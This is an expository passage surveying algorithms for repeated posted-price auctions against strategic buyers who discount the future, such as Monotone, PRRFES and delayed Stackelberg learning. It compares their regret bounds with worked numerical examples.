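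A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper by Deng and colleagues, described its core as a mixture of three sales methods from earlier work: a free item, the best fixed price, and a posted price with a fee. The paper adds a posted price drawn at random, and the reviewer asked for a clearer account of what this contributes. A random price can make lying hurt the buyer in the current round, since the price sometimes falls between his real value and the one he reports.

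Deng and colleagues prove low regret against a constant fraction of the optimal dynamic mechanism's revenue, whereas earlier work on learning used static mechanisms as the benchmark. Whether the new benchmark is harder to meet depends on the fraction and on the distribution of the buyer's values. Ashlagi and colleagues mention an earlier bank-account mechanism that guarantees one third of the optimum. For values uniform on [0, 1], the optimum is nearly 1/2 per round, so the guarantee is about 1/6, less than the 1/4 from the best fixed price. The dynamic benchmark is more demanding for skewed distributions, where linking rounds earns many times the static revenue.

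### When the seller discounts too

So far the seller has been perfectly patient. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) gives the buyer and the seller separate discount weights. The buyer has one fixed value. The seller knows the distribution it was drawn from and maximises expected revenue instead of limiting worst-case regret.

If the seller and buyer discount future rounds equally, the seller can do no better than to post the price that is optimal for a single sale in every round. According to Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, the advice to commit to a single price goes back to economists writing in the 1970s and 1980s. Vanunts and Drutsa found a second rule that earns exactly as much. Under this rule, which they call the "big deal", the buyer either pays one large sum in the first round and gets the good free in every later round, or gets nothing.

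When the seller is less patient than the buyer, she earns more than a constant price would bring by offering the big deal, a single upfront payment for the whole series. She gets the money before her own discounting reduces its value. Suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount weights add up to 10 for the seller and 100 for the buyer. A constant price of 1/2 sells with probability 1/2 and earns 10/4 = 2.5. A buyer with value 1/2 or more would also pay 50 at the start for the whole series, and that offer earns 25 on average.

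When the buyer is less patient than the seller, as in advertising, prices that respond to his answers can beat a constant price. In an example with two rounds, a buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, and a seller who does not discount, a constant price of 1/2 earns 0.5. Suppose the seller instead offers 4/7 first, then repeats that price after a sale or drops to 2/7 after a refusal. Against a myopic buyer, this earns 28/49, about 0.57. A buyer who weights the second round by γ refuses the first offer unless his value is at least $(4+2\gamma)/7$, which reduces her revenue to $(28-12\gamma)/49$. That is below 0.5 once γ exceeds about 0.29, and about 0.33 for a fully patient buyer.

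Against a more patient buyer, smaller price changes still raise the seller's revenue, but only slightly. At γ = 0.9, the best two-round rule starts at a price of about 0.481, raises it to 0.522 after a sale or lowers it to 0.476 after a refusal, and earns 0.501.

With more rounds there is in general no formula for the optimal prices. Vanunts and Drutsa reduce the problem to maximising a function of many variables, which they do numerically. Some of the optimal rules are inconsistent, meaning they offer a price below one the buyer has already accepted, or above one he has already refused. A seller facing a myopic buyer would have no reason to do either.

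## Prices for a buyer whose value stays the same

Mohri and Muñoz Medina point out that both earlier lower bounds on regret, $T_\gamma/12$ and order $\log\log T$, apply when a buyer with one fixed value $v$ plans ahead, even though such a buyer should be the easiest to learn about. Since 2013, a series of pricing rules has come steadily closer to the larger of the two bounds.

One example illustrates most of these rules. The buyer's value is 0.8 and his discount factor is γ = 0.99, which gives him an effective horizon of 100 rounds. The game lasts a million rounds, so the strategic-regret benchmark is 800,000.

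### Lowering the price until he accepts

Amin and colleagues proposed the first rule, which they called Monotone. The seller starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by a constant $\beta$, slightly below 1, after every refusal. The price stops falling once the buyer accepts. They proved that a forward-looking buyer never refuses after his first purchase, because he does better to make all his refusals first and then pay the lower price every time. He can therefore mislead the seller only by delaying his first purchase after the price has fallen below his value.

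If he refuses a price $p$ for one more round, he gives up $v-p$ now and saves $p-\beta p$ in every later round. The later rounds have a total weight of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so he accepts as soon as

$$v-p \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\beta)\,p .$$

The seller's problem is how fast to let the price fall. If it falls slowly, she goes many rounds without a sale, about $\log(1/v)/(1-\beta)$ of them before she even reaches $v$. If it falls quickly, holding out saves the buyer more, and he stops further below $v$. Amin and colleagues set $\beta=\sqrt T/(1+\sqrt T)$, which requires her to know $T$ but not γ, and proved that regret is at most

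$$\sqrt T\left(4vT_\gamma+2v\log\tfrac1v\right)+v .$$

In the example, each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1 per cent. A truthful buyer would start buying after 224 refusals, and the seller's regret would be under 800. The forward-looking buyer refuses another 94 times and starts buying at a price of 0.728. The seller then loses 0.072 in each remaining round, about 72,500 in total.

If the seller knows γ, she can lower the price more slowly for a more patient buyer. Mohri and Muñoz Medina report regret of order $\sqrt{T_\gamma T}+\sqrt T$ with $\beta = 1-1/\sqrt{T\,T_\gamma}$. In the example, the buyer then stops at 0.792 and regret falls to about 9,700. If she doesn't know γ, the bound is of order $T_\gamma\sqrt T$, which exceeds $T$ once $T_\gamma$ exceeds $\sqrt T$ (1,000 rounds here), so it gives no useful guarantee for very patient buyers.

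### Why falling prices cannot beat √T

A better sequence of falling prices would not help much. Mohri and Muñoz Medina proved that any rule that lowers its price until the buyer first accepts, then keeps that price, has regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{T-\sqrt T}$ for some buyer value, even if the buyer is truthful.

A slightly simplified version of their argument uses values between 1/2 and 1. Suppose first that a buyer with such a value has to wait more than $\sqrt T$ rounds for a price he will accept. The seller loses at least 1/2 in each of those rounds, so her regret is at least $\tfrac12\sqrt T$.

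Suppose instead that every such buyer accepts within $\sqrt T$ rounds. The price then falls from 1 to 1/2 in at most $\sqrt T$ steps, so the average step is at least $1/(2\sqrt T)$ wide. A buyer whose value lies inside a step pays the price at the bottom of it. Averaged over all values, the price is therefore at least $1/(4\sqrt T)$ below the value, and uneven steps only increase this gap. The seller loses this gap in at least $T-\sqrt T$ rounds, so her average regret is at least about $\tfrac14\sqrt T$, and her regret for some value is at least as large as the average.

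Against a truthful buyer, this comes to 250 over a million rounds, while Kleinberg and Leighton's search would lose only a few units. Mohri and Muñoz Medina also proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T_\gamma T}+\sqrt T$ for a forward-looking buyer when the price falls in ever smaller steps, as Monotone's does. Monotone with $\beta$ tuned to γ is therefore as good as any rule of that kind. To do better, the seller has to let prices rise as well as fall, and then she needs another way to discourage lies.

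### Making a refusal last

Mohri and Muñoz Medina's remedy is to make the buyer lose more from each refusal. They keep Kleinberg and Leighton's search, with its phases of ever smaller upward steps, but after a refusal the seller repeats the same price until she has offered it $r$ times, and then lowers it. They call this the penalised fast search. The buyer can still push later prices down by lying, but he must first go $r$ rounds without the item.

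To find how far below the buyer's value a refused price $p$ can be, let $\delta_l$ be the most the price can later fall below $p$ after a refusal, and let $\delta_r$ be the rise that follows an acceptance. All surplus from here on is discounted to the current round.

If he refuses, he gets nothing for $r$ rounds and at most $v-p+\delta_l$ in each round after that, which is worth no more than $\frac{\gamma^r}{1-\gamma}(v-p+\delta_l)$. If he accepts, he gets $v-p$ at once. He could then refuse the next price, $p+\delta_r$, sit out its penalty, and accept everything afterwards. The search never goes above a price he has refused, so this earns him at least $\frac{\gamma^{r+1}}{1-\gamma}(v-p-\delta_r)$ more. He refuses only if the first amount is larger:

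$$(v-p)+\frac{\gamma^{r+1}}{1-\gamma}(v-p-\delta_r)\;<\;\frac{\gamma^r}{1-\gamma}(v-p+\delta_l).$$

Collecting the terms in $v-p$ on the left leaves a factor of $1-\gamma^r$, and so

$$v-p\;<\;\frac{\gamma^r}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^r)}\,(\delta_l+\gamma\delta_r).$$

The calculation leaves out the end of the game, but including it would only tighten the inequality. The factor $\gamma^r$ shrinks geometrically, so if the penalty is long enough, the buyer is willing to lie only about prices almost equal to his value.

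The regret bound adds up three losses. The search has at most $K=\lceil\log_2\log_2 T\rceil+1$ phases, each with one refused price, and each refused price loses the seller $v$ in $r$ rounds. Accepted prices lose at most 1 per phase, as they do against a truthful buyer. Finally, a lie can leave the whole rest of the game at prices slightly too low. Since $\delta_l$ and $\delta_r$ are at most 1/2, the total is at most

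$$(vr+1)K+\frac{(1+\gamma)\,\gamma^r\,T}{2(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^r)} .$$

The last term explains why the penalty must grow with the length of the game. The search never returns above a refused price, so the damage from one successful lie lasts until round $T$. To keep that damage small, the seller needs $\gamma^r$ to be about $1/T$, which takes roughly $T_\gamma\log T$ penalty rounds. Regret over all the phases is of order $T_\gamma\log T\log\log T$.

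In the example, the best penalty by Mohri and Muñoz Medina's formula is 1,376 rounds. The seller loses 0.8 a round for that long for each of six refused prices, or about 6,600 in all. She loses at most about 100 more to the buyer's lies, so the bound on her regret is about 6,700. That is less than even the tuned version of Monotone loses, and the advantage widens as $T$ grows. The seller must know $T$ and an upper limit on γ, and her regret then depends on that limit instead of the buyer's actual γ.

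Mohri and Muñoz Medina add that for γ of at most 1/2 the seller can set $r=1$, with no extra rounds, and keep regret of order $\log\log T$. This is a mistake, since the last term of their bound is then proportional to $T$. Suppose a buyer with value 0.55 and γ = 1/2 faces a first price of 0.5. If he accepts, no later price is below 0.5, so his total discounted surplus is at most 0.1. If he refuses, the next price is 0.25, and buying once at that price is worth 0.15 to him after discounting. So he refuses, the seller never charges more than 0.5, and she loses at least 0.05 in every round.

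They also simulated both rules against a buyer who answers as if his value were one of 0.03, 0.06 and so on up to his real value, whichever earns him the most. In one set of runs, neither rule was given γ, and the penalty was $r=\log T$. In the other, both rules were given γ, and $r$ and $\beta$ took their best values. The penalised search did exponentially better than Monotone in both sets, and its regret grew like $\log T$ in the first. Having γ made little difference to the penalised search.

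The simulated buyer, however, is less able to exploit the seller than the buyer in the theorems, because he must choose from a short list of values to imitate and cannot pretend that his value is only slightly different. In the running example, his best response to the tuned Monotone would be to act as if his value were 0.792, which is not on the list. A penalty of $\log T$ is also very small, about 14 rounds in a game of a million. At γ = 0.9 the theoretical bound for such a penalty is larger than $T$, so the good results in the first set of runs may be partly due to the buyer's limited options.

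### Sellers who do not know how long the game will last

An ad exchange rarely knows how many more rounds an advertiser will stay for. Alexey Drutsa studied this problem in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* (2017) and found that simple adaptations of the earlier rules to an unknown horizon have worse regret, in some cases linear in $T$. He traced this to the seller never asking for more than a price the buyer has refused, so that a refusal at 0.5 rules out asking for 0.6. This restriction seems sensible when the buyer's value never changes.

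Drutsa sorts pricing rules by how closely they follow this idea. A consistent rule never goes below a price the buyer has accepted or above one he has refused, as in binary search. A weakly consistent rule may first repeat a price several times before going higher or lower, and it is also regular if the prices that follow do not depend on the number of repeats. The penalised fast search is of this type. A right-consistent rule never goes below an accepted price, but it may go back above a refused one.

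No regular weakly consistent rule that ignores the horizon is no-regret. Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, proved this for every way of discounting the future, using an argument that needs only two price cuts. Suppose that the seller's first price is $p_1$, and that some sequence of answers brings the price down to $p_1-\Delta$ and later lower still. After the second cut, weak consistency keeps every later price at or below $p_1-\Delta$. A buyer whose value is $p_1+\varepsilon$, slightly above $p_1$, has two kinds of strategy. If he lets the price rise above $p_1$, it never comes back below $p_1$, and he earns at most $\varepsilon$ a round. If he answers to get both cuts, he can earn at least $\Delta+\varepsilon$ in every round after the second cut. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, he prefers the cuts.

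For instance, suppose the seller offers 0.5, cuts the price to 0.25 after ten refusals, and cuts it again after ten more. At γ = 0.9, a buyer with value 0.53 earns at most 0.3 in discounted surplus if the price ever goes above 0.5. He can earn at least 0.34 by refusing for twenty rounds and then accepting every offer, so he never pays more than 0.5. The seller therefore loses at least 0.03 a round, or 30,000 over a million rounds.

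Longer penalties reduce the loss per round, but the loss continues forever. With twenty refusals before each cut, the same trick works for values up to about 0.5037, so the loss per round is nearly ten times smaller. The penalised fast search avoids this continuing loss only because its penalty lengthens with $T$, which requires the seller to know $T$.

### Going back above a refused price

Drutsa's solution was to drop the consistency requirement for refusals but keep it for acceptances. His rule, PRRFES (Penalized Reject-Revising Fast Exploiting Search), treats a refusal as evidence that might be false and checks it again later.

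The rule works in phases $l=0,1,2,\dots$. Phase $l$ uses the price increment $\varepsilon_l=2^{-2^l}$, so the increments are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Each phase starts from the last price $q$ that the buyer accepted, or from 0 if he has accepted none.

1. The seller offers $q+\varepsilon_l$, $q+2\varepsilon_l$ and so on until the buyer refuses.
2. She repeats the refused price for up to $r-1$ more rounds. If he accepts it in one of them, she carries on upwards as if he had accepted at once.
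3. If he keeps refusing, she offers the last accepted price for $2^{2^l}$ rounds, which is 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. His answers in these rounds have no effect on later prices, so he answers truthfully and buys.
4. She starts the next phase from that price with the smaller increment, and may climb past the price he refused.

Accepting during the penalty leads to the same later prices as accepting immediately, so a buyer who intends to accept has no reason to wait. He either accepts at once or refuses all $r$ times.

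Suppose the buyer with value 0.8 lies by rejecting the first price, 0.5. After the penalty he gets two items free, since he has not yet accepted any price. But the next phase offers 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in turn, so he soon faces 0.5 again. Under the penalised fast search, the same lie would have capped the price at 0.5 for the rest of the game.

The bound on lies takes a simple form here. If the buyer refuses $p$, the best he can hope for after the penalty is to buy at the last accepted price, $p-\varepsilon_l$, for ever. That is worth at most $\frac{\gamma^r}{1-\gamma}(v-p+\varepsilon_l)$. Accepting is worth at least $v-p$. So he refuses only if

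$$v-p<\kappa\,\varepsilon_l,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\gamma^r}{1-\gamma-\gamma^r},$$

provided that $\gamma^r<1-\gamma$. The proviso means that one purchase now must be worth more to him than purchases in all the rounds after the penalty, at the same surplus per round.

A lie can thus leave the value at most $(1+\kappa)\varepsilon_l$ above the price at which the next phase starts. The next climb may take up to $1+\kappa$ times as many steps as the increments alone would require, and it then corrects the error. In each phase the climb loses the seller at most $(1+\kappa)^2/2$, the penalty loses $rv$, and the $1/\varepsilon_l$ rounds at the last accepted price lose at most $1+\kappa$. Those last stretches grow so fast that at most $\log_2\log_2T+2$ phases fit into $T$ rounds, which gives a regret of at most

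$$\left(rv+\frac{(2+\kappa)^2-1}{2}\right)(\log_2\log_2T+2).$$

Neither $r$ nor κ depends on $T$. For a fixed γ the regret is of order $\log\log T$, the best possible order for posted prices even against a truthful buyer. As the buyer becomes more patient, the necessary penalty grows like $T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$, compared with $T_\gamma\log T$ for the penalised fast search. To choose $r$, the seller needs only an upper limit on γ. In the running example, a penalty of 482 rounds gives a regret bound of about 2,500.

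Drutsa extended the guarantee beyond constant discount factors to discount weights that fall by the same or a growing proportion each round. It fails for a buyer whose weight on round $t$ is $1/(t(t+1))$. The weights on all later rounds then add up to $t$ times the weight on round $t$, so a penalty of any fixed length eventually becomes too short to deter him.

### How many penalty rounds at γ = 0.75?

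Drutsa's first analysis fixed κ at 1, and the refined analysis lets it vary. The bound then holds for any number of penalty rounds $r$ with $\gamma^r<1-\gamma$. At γ = 0.75, this reduces the minimum from 8 rounds to 5, since $0.75^5\approx0.237$ is below $1-\gamma=0.25$ but $0.75^4\approx0.316$ is not. At γ = 0.95, the minimum drops from 72 rounds to 59.

However, a seller should not take the drop from 8 to 5 as advice, because with 5 rounds the condition only just holds. The buyer can then lie about prices far below his value, and κ becomes very large. For a buyer with value 1 and a million rounds, the formula gives the following:

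| Penalty rounds $r$ | κ | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.7 | 1,381 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 98 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 72 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 72 |

Eight rounds is still the best choice. The refinement lowers the bound slightly, since the original analysis, which fixes κ at 1, gives 76 for the same 8 rounds. Drutsa estimates, ignoring rounding, that a better κ improves the constant by 1.5 per cent at γ = 0.75, 6.3 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 33 per cent at γ = 0.05.

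### Never lowering a price

Drutsa saw a drawback in PRRFES because a seller who lowers a price after a refusal and later raises it above the refused level may confuse the buyer. He asked whether a weakly consistent rule could do as well without knowing $T$. Such a rule fails if it cuts the price twice, so he looked for one that never cuts it.

The algorithm prePRRFES keeps the same phases, but the seller tests each price one step early. The seller charges the last price the buyer agreed to and treats the buyer's response as an answer to the next price up. The first price is 0. Accepting it means agreeing to 0.5, and accepting 0.5 means agreeing to 1.

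A buyer with value 0.8 who understands this takes the free item and then refuses 0.5, even though it is below his value, because accepting would push the price to 1 permanently. He buys nothing during the penalty, then buys at 0.5 in the rounds that follow. In the next phase the step above 0.5 is 0.75, so he accepts 0.5, starts paying 0.75, and then refuses at that price to keep it from reaching 1. He now normally reveals his value by refusing prices below it, and the price never falls.

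The penalty must now be long enough that the buyer does not refuse when the next price is also comfortably below his value, but short enough that he is willing to refuse when the next price is too high. Otherwise he would take one item and let the price rise out of reach. Drutsa showed that both conditions hold when $r$ lies between $\log_\gamma(1-\gamma^2)$ and $\log_\gamma(1-\gamma)$, as long as the stretch after the penalty is long enough to be worth waiting for. For γ above $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, about 0.618, this range contains a whole number, and regret is again of order $\log\log T$.

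At γ = 0.75 the range runs from 2.9 to 4.8, so the penalty has to be 3 or 4 rounds. The seller therefore needs fairly tight lower and upper bounds on γ. A penalty of 4 rounds suits buyers whose γ is between about 0.725 and 0.786, whereas PRRFES with a long penalty works for any buyer less patient than the seller planned for.

The seller must also be sure that the buyer looks ahead. A myopic buyer with value 0.8 accepts 0, accepts 0.5, and then faces a price of 1 in every remaining round, so the seller collects 0.5 in total from a game worth 800,000 to her. Drutsa accepts this linear regret in exchange for never lowering the price. Since a real exchange will meet both myopic and forward-looking buyers, the regret makes prePRRFES more an answer to a theoretical question than a rule to use. The published version, *Weakly Consistent Optimal Pricing Algorithms in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions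 with Strategic Buyer* (2018), adds that prices that never fall are nearly necessary for a weakly consistent rule to be no-regret, so a seller who insists on weak consistency can hardly avoid this problem.

### Offering two options in each round

Every rule so far lets the buyer only accept or reject a price, and the seller earns nothing from a rejection. Zuo (2026) instead lets the seller offer two contracts at once, one for the whole item and one for a smaller share at a lower price. The smaller share can be a lower level of service, part of a divisible good, or a chance of getting the item.

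Suppose the seller has narrowed the value to an interval of width $\delta$ that starts at $\underline v$. She offers a share of $1-\delta$ for $(1-\delta)\underline v$, or the whole item for $\underline v+\delta^2/2$. If the interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9, the buyer can have 80 per cent of the item for 0.56 or all of it for 0.72. A buyer with value 0.8 gets a surplus of 0.08 from either option. A myopic buyer takes the whole item if his value is above 0.8 and the partial share if it is below. His choice halves the interval, much as in binary search, and he pays whichever option he takes.

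To stop a forward-looking buyer from misleading her, the seller repeats the same two options for a whole phase, of length about $T_\gamma(1+\log(1/\delta))$, and requires him to choose the same one every time. If he switches, she never sells to him again. A buyer who wants to mislead her must therefore take the worse option throughout the phase, which is long enough that later gains cannot make up for the loss. The next interval extends slightly past the midpoint, so a buyer whose value is very close to the midpoint can choose either option without misleading her. Each phase shrinks the interval to at most 5/8 of its width.

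In each round of a phase the seller loses an amount proportional to $\delta$. Since $\delta$ shrinks geometrically while the phases lengthen only slowly, the total loss over any number of phases is of order $T_\gamma$, so for a fixed $\gamma$ the regret of Zuo's rule does not grow with $T$. With posted prices the regret does grow with $T$, because the number of phases grows with $T$ and each phase includes a refused price that loses the seller the whole value for many rounds, however narrow the interval has become. Zuo also proved that no menu can do better than order $T_\gamma$, so the buyer's patience limits the seller here just as it does with posted prices.

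Zuo gives no numerical constant, and $\log_2\log_2T$ is only a little over 4 at a million rounds, so posted prices might well do better at realistic lengths. The threat to stop selling is also harsh, because a buyer who switches once by mistake loses every later chance to buy.

Zuo also showed that the seller would do no better by skipping the learning, asking the buyer for his value, and committing to a full schedule of shares and payments for each possible report. She can turn any learning rule into such a schedule by promising each type of buyer what he would have got by playing his best strategy. Turning a schedule into a learning rule is harder because a schedule may charge two buyers different amounts for the same share in the same round, which a menu cannot do. Zuo charges both the lower amount and adds the difference to the next round's payment, increased to make up for the buyer's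 discounting. The buyer is indifferent, and the seller, who does not discount, earns slightly more. The same equivalence holds between posted prices and schedules that deliver either the whole item or nothing in each round.

### The rules compared

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) instead gives an algorithm that delays the seller's use of the buyer's answers, with regret of order $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$. This is better than PRRFES when the buyer is patient, so that $T_\gamma$ is large, and worse when $T_\gamma$ is small. Drutsa has since extended his work to auctions with several bidders.

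The last column below gives regret in the running example, with $v=0.8$, γ = 0.99 and a million rounds. The figures for Monotone are the seller's actual regret against a buyer who plays his best strategy. The others are upper bounds that assume the seller's limit on γ is exact.

| Rule | Order of regret | What the seller must know about γ | Must she know $T$? | Regret in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
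| Monotone | $T_\gamma\sqrt T$ | Nothing | Yes | 72,500 |
| Monotone, tuned to γ | $\sqrt{T_\gamma T}+\sqrt T$ | Its value | Yes | 9,700 |
| Penalised fast search | $T_\gamma\log T\log\log T$ | An upper limit | Yes | At most 6,700 |
| PRRFES | $T_\gamma\log T_\gamma\log\log T$ | An upper limit | No | At most 2,500 |
| prePRRFES | $\log\log T$ for a fixed γ above 0.618 | Upper and lower limits, and that the buyer plans ahead | No | At most 2,900 |
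| Two-option menus | $T_\gamma$ | An upper limit | No | Constant not stated |

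## Slowing the learner down when values vary

The pricing rules compared above all rely on the buyer's value staying the same. If his value changes from round to round, a buyer who accepts a price of 0.5 today and refuses it tomorrow may be truthful both times. A seller who stopped selling to anyone who switched, as the two-option menus require, would soon lose a truthful buyer. She learns very little from one answer, so she has to estimate how often the buyer accepts each price. As before, the values are independent draws from a distribution she doesn't know, and the benchmark is the best fixed price against a truthful buyer.

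### Exploring for long enough

Amin and colleagues gave an early algorithm for this case, which they called Phased. The seller has a finite list $\mathcal P$ of prices and works in phases of 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. In phase $i$, which lasts $T_i=2^i$ rounds, she first offers every price on the list $S_i$ times, where

$$S_i=\min\left(\frac{T_i}{|\mathcal P|},\;T_i^{\alpha}\right)$$

and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that she chooses. These are the explore rounds. In the rest of the phase, the exploit rounds, she offers whichever price earned the most while she was exploring. With ten prices and $\alpha=1/2$, a phase of 65,536 rounds contains 256 trials of each price and 62,976 exploit rounds.

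The buyer has no reason to lie in exploit rounds, because the seller ignores those answers. A lie in an explore round can lower the price for the rest of the phase, but it has less effect when exploration is longer. Suppose the buyer's values are uniform between 0 and 1, the prices are 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and γ = 0.9. If the buyer answers truthfully, a price of 0.5 earns the seller 0.25 per round on average and a price of 0.2 earns 0.16. To bring the price down to 0.2, the buyer must make 0.5 look worse than 0.2 by accepting it in fewer than 32 per cent of its trials instead of 50 per cent. The cheapest way to do this is to refuse whenever his value is between 0.5 and 0.68, which costs him 0.09 each time on average. With 10 trials of 0.5, he needs only about two such lies. With 256 trials he needs about 46, which cost him more than 4 in total. The lower price is worth at most 1.95 to him when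 the exploit rounds begin, and he would also have to mislead the seller about 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7.

The proof turns this into a limit on the number of lies. Suppose the buyer tells $C$ lies in a phase, each of which loses him at least $\lambda$. They hurt him least if he tells them in the last $C$ explore rounds. Measured at the start of the exploit rounds, they then lose him at least $\lambda(\gamma^{-C}-1)/(1-\gamma)$, and everything he gains later is worth at most $T_\gamma$. So he will not tell more than

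$$C=\frac{\log\left(1+(1-\gamma)T_\gamma/\lambda\right)}{\log(1/\gamma)}$$

of them. For γ = 0.9 and $\lambda=0.01$ this is about 44. Because the buyer cannot foresee his values, the theorem itself allows for chance and uses a larger limit. In a game of a million rounds, the probability that he tells 175 or more such lies about a given price in one phase is at most one in a million. The limit does not depend on the length of the phase, so as the phases grow, lies make up a vanishing share of the trials.

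This argument does not cover lies that cost the buyer less than $\lambda$, so Amin and colleagues need an assumption that makes those harmless. They require the sale rate $F(p)=\Pr[v\ge p]$ to satisfy $|F(p)-F(p')|\le K|p-p'|$ for some constant $K$, so a small change in price cannot cause a large change in sales. The assumption fails, for example, when a buyer's value is 0.6 in four rounds out of five and 0.2 otherwise. A price of 0.6 would earn 0.48 per round if he were truthful, but he gets no surplus at that price and loses nothing by refusing it. The seller then settles on 0.5, which earns 0.4 per round. The seller does not need to know $K$, and regret depends on it only logarithmically.

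The resulting regret is of order

$$T^{\alpha}+T_\gamma^{1/\alpha},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the price list. The term $T^\alpha$ is the revenue she gives up by exploring. The term $T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$ comes from the early phases, when the buyer can still afford enough lies to mislead her. She is safe once $S_i$ exceeds a multiple of $T_\gamma\log T$, and since $S_i$ is about $T_i^\alpha$, this takes phases of length roughly $T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore ends the dangerous period sooner but increases the exploration in every later phase. If $T_\gamma=T^c$, the best choice is $\alpha=\sqrt c$, which gives regret of order $T^{\sqrt c}$. For a million rounds and an effective horizon of 32, $c$ is about 1/4 and regret is of order $\sqrt T$, or 1,000, while the lower bound is of order 32. To choose $\alpha$ this way the seller must know roughly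 how patient the buyer is.

The hidden factors can be enormous because they depend on $\Delta$, the difference in revenue per round between the best price on the list and the next best. In the ten-price example, 0.5 earns 0.25 and its neighbours earn 0.24, so $\Delta=0.01$. The proof then needs more than two million trials of each price in a phase, so it gives no useful guarantee for a game of a million rounds. The seller would actually lose only 0.01 per round by settling on 0.4 or 0.6, but the proof counts every round at a wrong price as a loss of 1.

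### A buyer who soon stops lying

Phased also wastes information, because the seller ignores every answer from the exploit rounds and from earlier phases. Mohri and Muñoz Medina, in *Revenue Optimization against Strategic Buyers*, use all the answers so far. Their algorithm adapts UCB, a standard bandit method that picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and a margin for uncertainty. If the buyer lies at most $L$ times, the lies can change the average revenue of a price $p$ by at most $Lp/n$ after $n$ trials of that price, so the seller widens the margin by that amount.

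For a finite price list, regret is of order $\log T/\Delta+|\mathcal P|\,T_\gamma$. If the seller may choose any price between 0 and 1 and the revenue curve has a single smoothly rounded peak, regret is of order $\sqrt T+T^{1/4}T_\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors.

The improvement depends on a different assumption about the buyer. Mohri and Muñoz Medina argue that no buyer could compute a perfect strategy when the seller chooses from a list of prices, because the number of situations he must plan for can grow like $T^{|\mathcal P|}$, which is $10^{60}$ for ten prices and a million rounds. They assume instead that he becomes truthful once no plan can increase his future surplus, discounted back to a fixed early round, by more than a small ε. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, he stops lying after 66 rounds.

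Perfect planning is hard to compute, which is a good reason to doubt that buyers do it, but that does not explain why they would stop looking ahead. A buyer with a constant discount factor faces the same trade-off in round 1,000 as in round 1. Discounting shrinks the loss from a lie and the gain from it by the same factor, so a lie worth telling at the start is still worth telling later. The seller therefore needs a method that works against a buyer who never stops looking ahead.

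### Acting only on old answers

Nika Haghtalab, Thodoris Lykouris, Sloan Nietert and Alexander Wei give such a method in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. Pricing is an example, with the seller as leader and the buyer as follower. The method applies to any repeated Stackelberg game in which the follower discounts the future and the leader does not.

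The leader waits before she uses an answer. Her action in round $t$ may depend only on what the follower did in round $t-D$ or earlier. A lie in round $t$ then changes nothing until round $t+D$. If the follower's payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, everything he can gain from the lie is worth at most

$$\sum_{s=D}^{\infty}\gamma^{s}=\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}=\gamma^{D}T_\gamma ,$$

where $T_\gamma$ stands for its long-run value $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose a lie would lose him more than this in the current round. He could answer truthfully that once, carry on with his old plan, and come out ahead. So he never gives up more than $\gamma^DT_\gamma$ in any round.

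To keep that amount below ε, the leader needs $D\ge\log(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)/\log(1/\gamma)$. Since $\log(1/\gamma)$ is always at least $1-\gamma=1/T_\gamma$, it is enough to set

$$D=\left\lceil T_\gamma\log\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil .$$

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, $T_\gamma$ is 10 and the logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.91, so $D$ is 70 rounds, although the exact condition is already met at 66. For γ = 0.99, $D$ is 922 rounds. $D$ grows slowly as ε shrinks because ε enters only through the logarithm. At γ = 0.9, reducing ε from 0.01 to one ten-millionth raises $D$ from 70 to 185.

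Every answer is now an approximate best response, meaning that the follower loses at most ε by giving it in the current round. In pricing, a buyer with value $v$ loses $v-p$ by refusing a price $p$ below his value, and $p-v$ by accepting a price above it. He lies only if his value is within ε of the price, so he always answers like a truthful buyer whose value differs from his by at most ε.

The delay alone does not make the seller's learning safe, because the buyer may choose whichever answer hurts her most, and the remaining errors need not average out. If she uses binary search and the buyer's value is always 0.505, he can refuse a price of 0.5 at a loss of only 0.005. She then never asks for more than 0.5, which loses her 5,000 over a million rounds. She avoids this mistake by moving the upper end of her interval to $p+\varepsilon$ after a refusal at price $p$, and the lower end to $p-\varepsilon$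 after a sale.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this division of labour is general. A delayed algorithm's regret against a discounting follower is at most its regret against the worst follower who always gives approximate best responses. The designer can therefore ignore the follower's long-term planning and look for an algorithm that tolerates small errors and late information. The follower doesn't have to be the same person throughout, because the discount factor can also represent the chance that he is still there next round, with someone similar replacing him if he leaves.

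### From parallel copies to batches

Running $D$ independent copies of any bandit algorithm in rotation turns it into a delayed one. Copy 1 sets the price in rounds 1, $D+1$, $2D+1$ and so on, so each copy has received the answer to its last offer before its next turn. The total regret is at most $D$ times the regret of a single copy over $T/D$ rounds.

If γ = 0.9 and ε is one millionth, the delay must be 162 rounds, so a seller using binary search runs 162 searches for the same number without sharing information between them. For an ordinary learner with regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, running 162 copies raises the regret over a million rounds from about 3,700 to about 38,000, ignoring constants.

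A better design uses a batched algorithm, in which the seller plans $B$ rounds at a time and looks at the answers only when the batch is over. Batching alone does not delay the use of answers enough, since a lie in the last round of one batch affects the first round of the next. But if two copies of the algorithm alternate batches, at least $B$ rounds always pass between an answer and its use. Haghtalab and colleagues show that this at most doubles the regret. There are usually better ways to fill a batch than asking the same question $B$ times.

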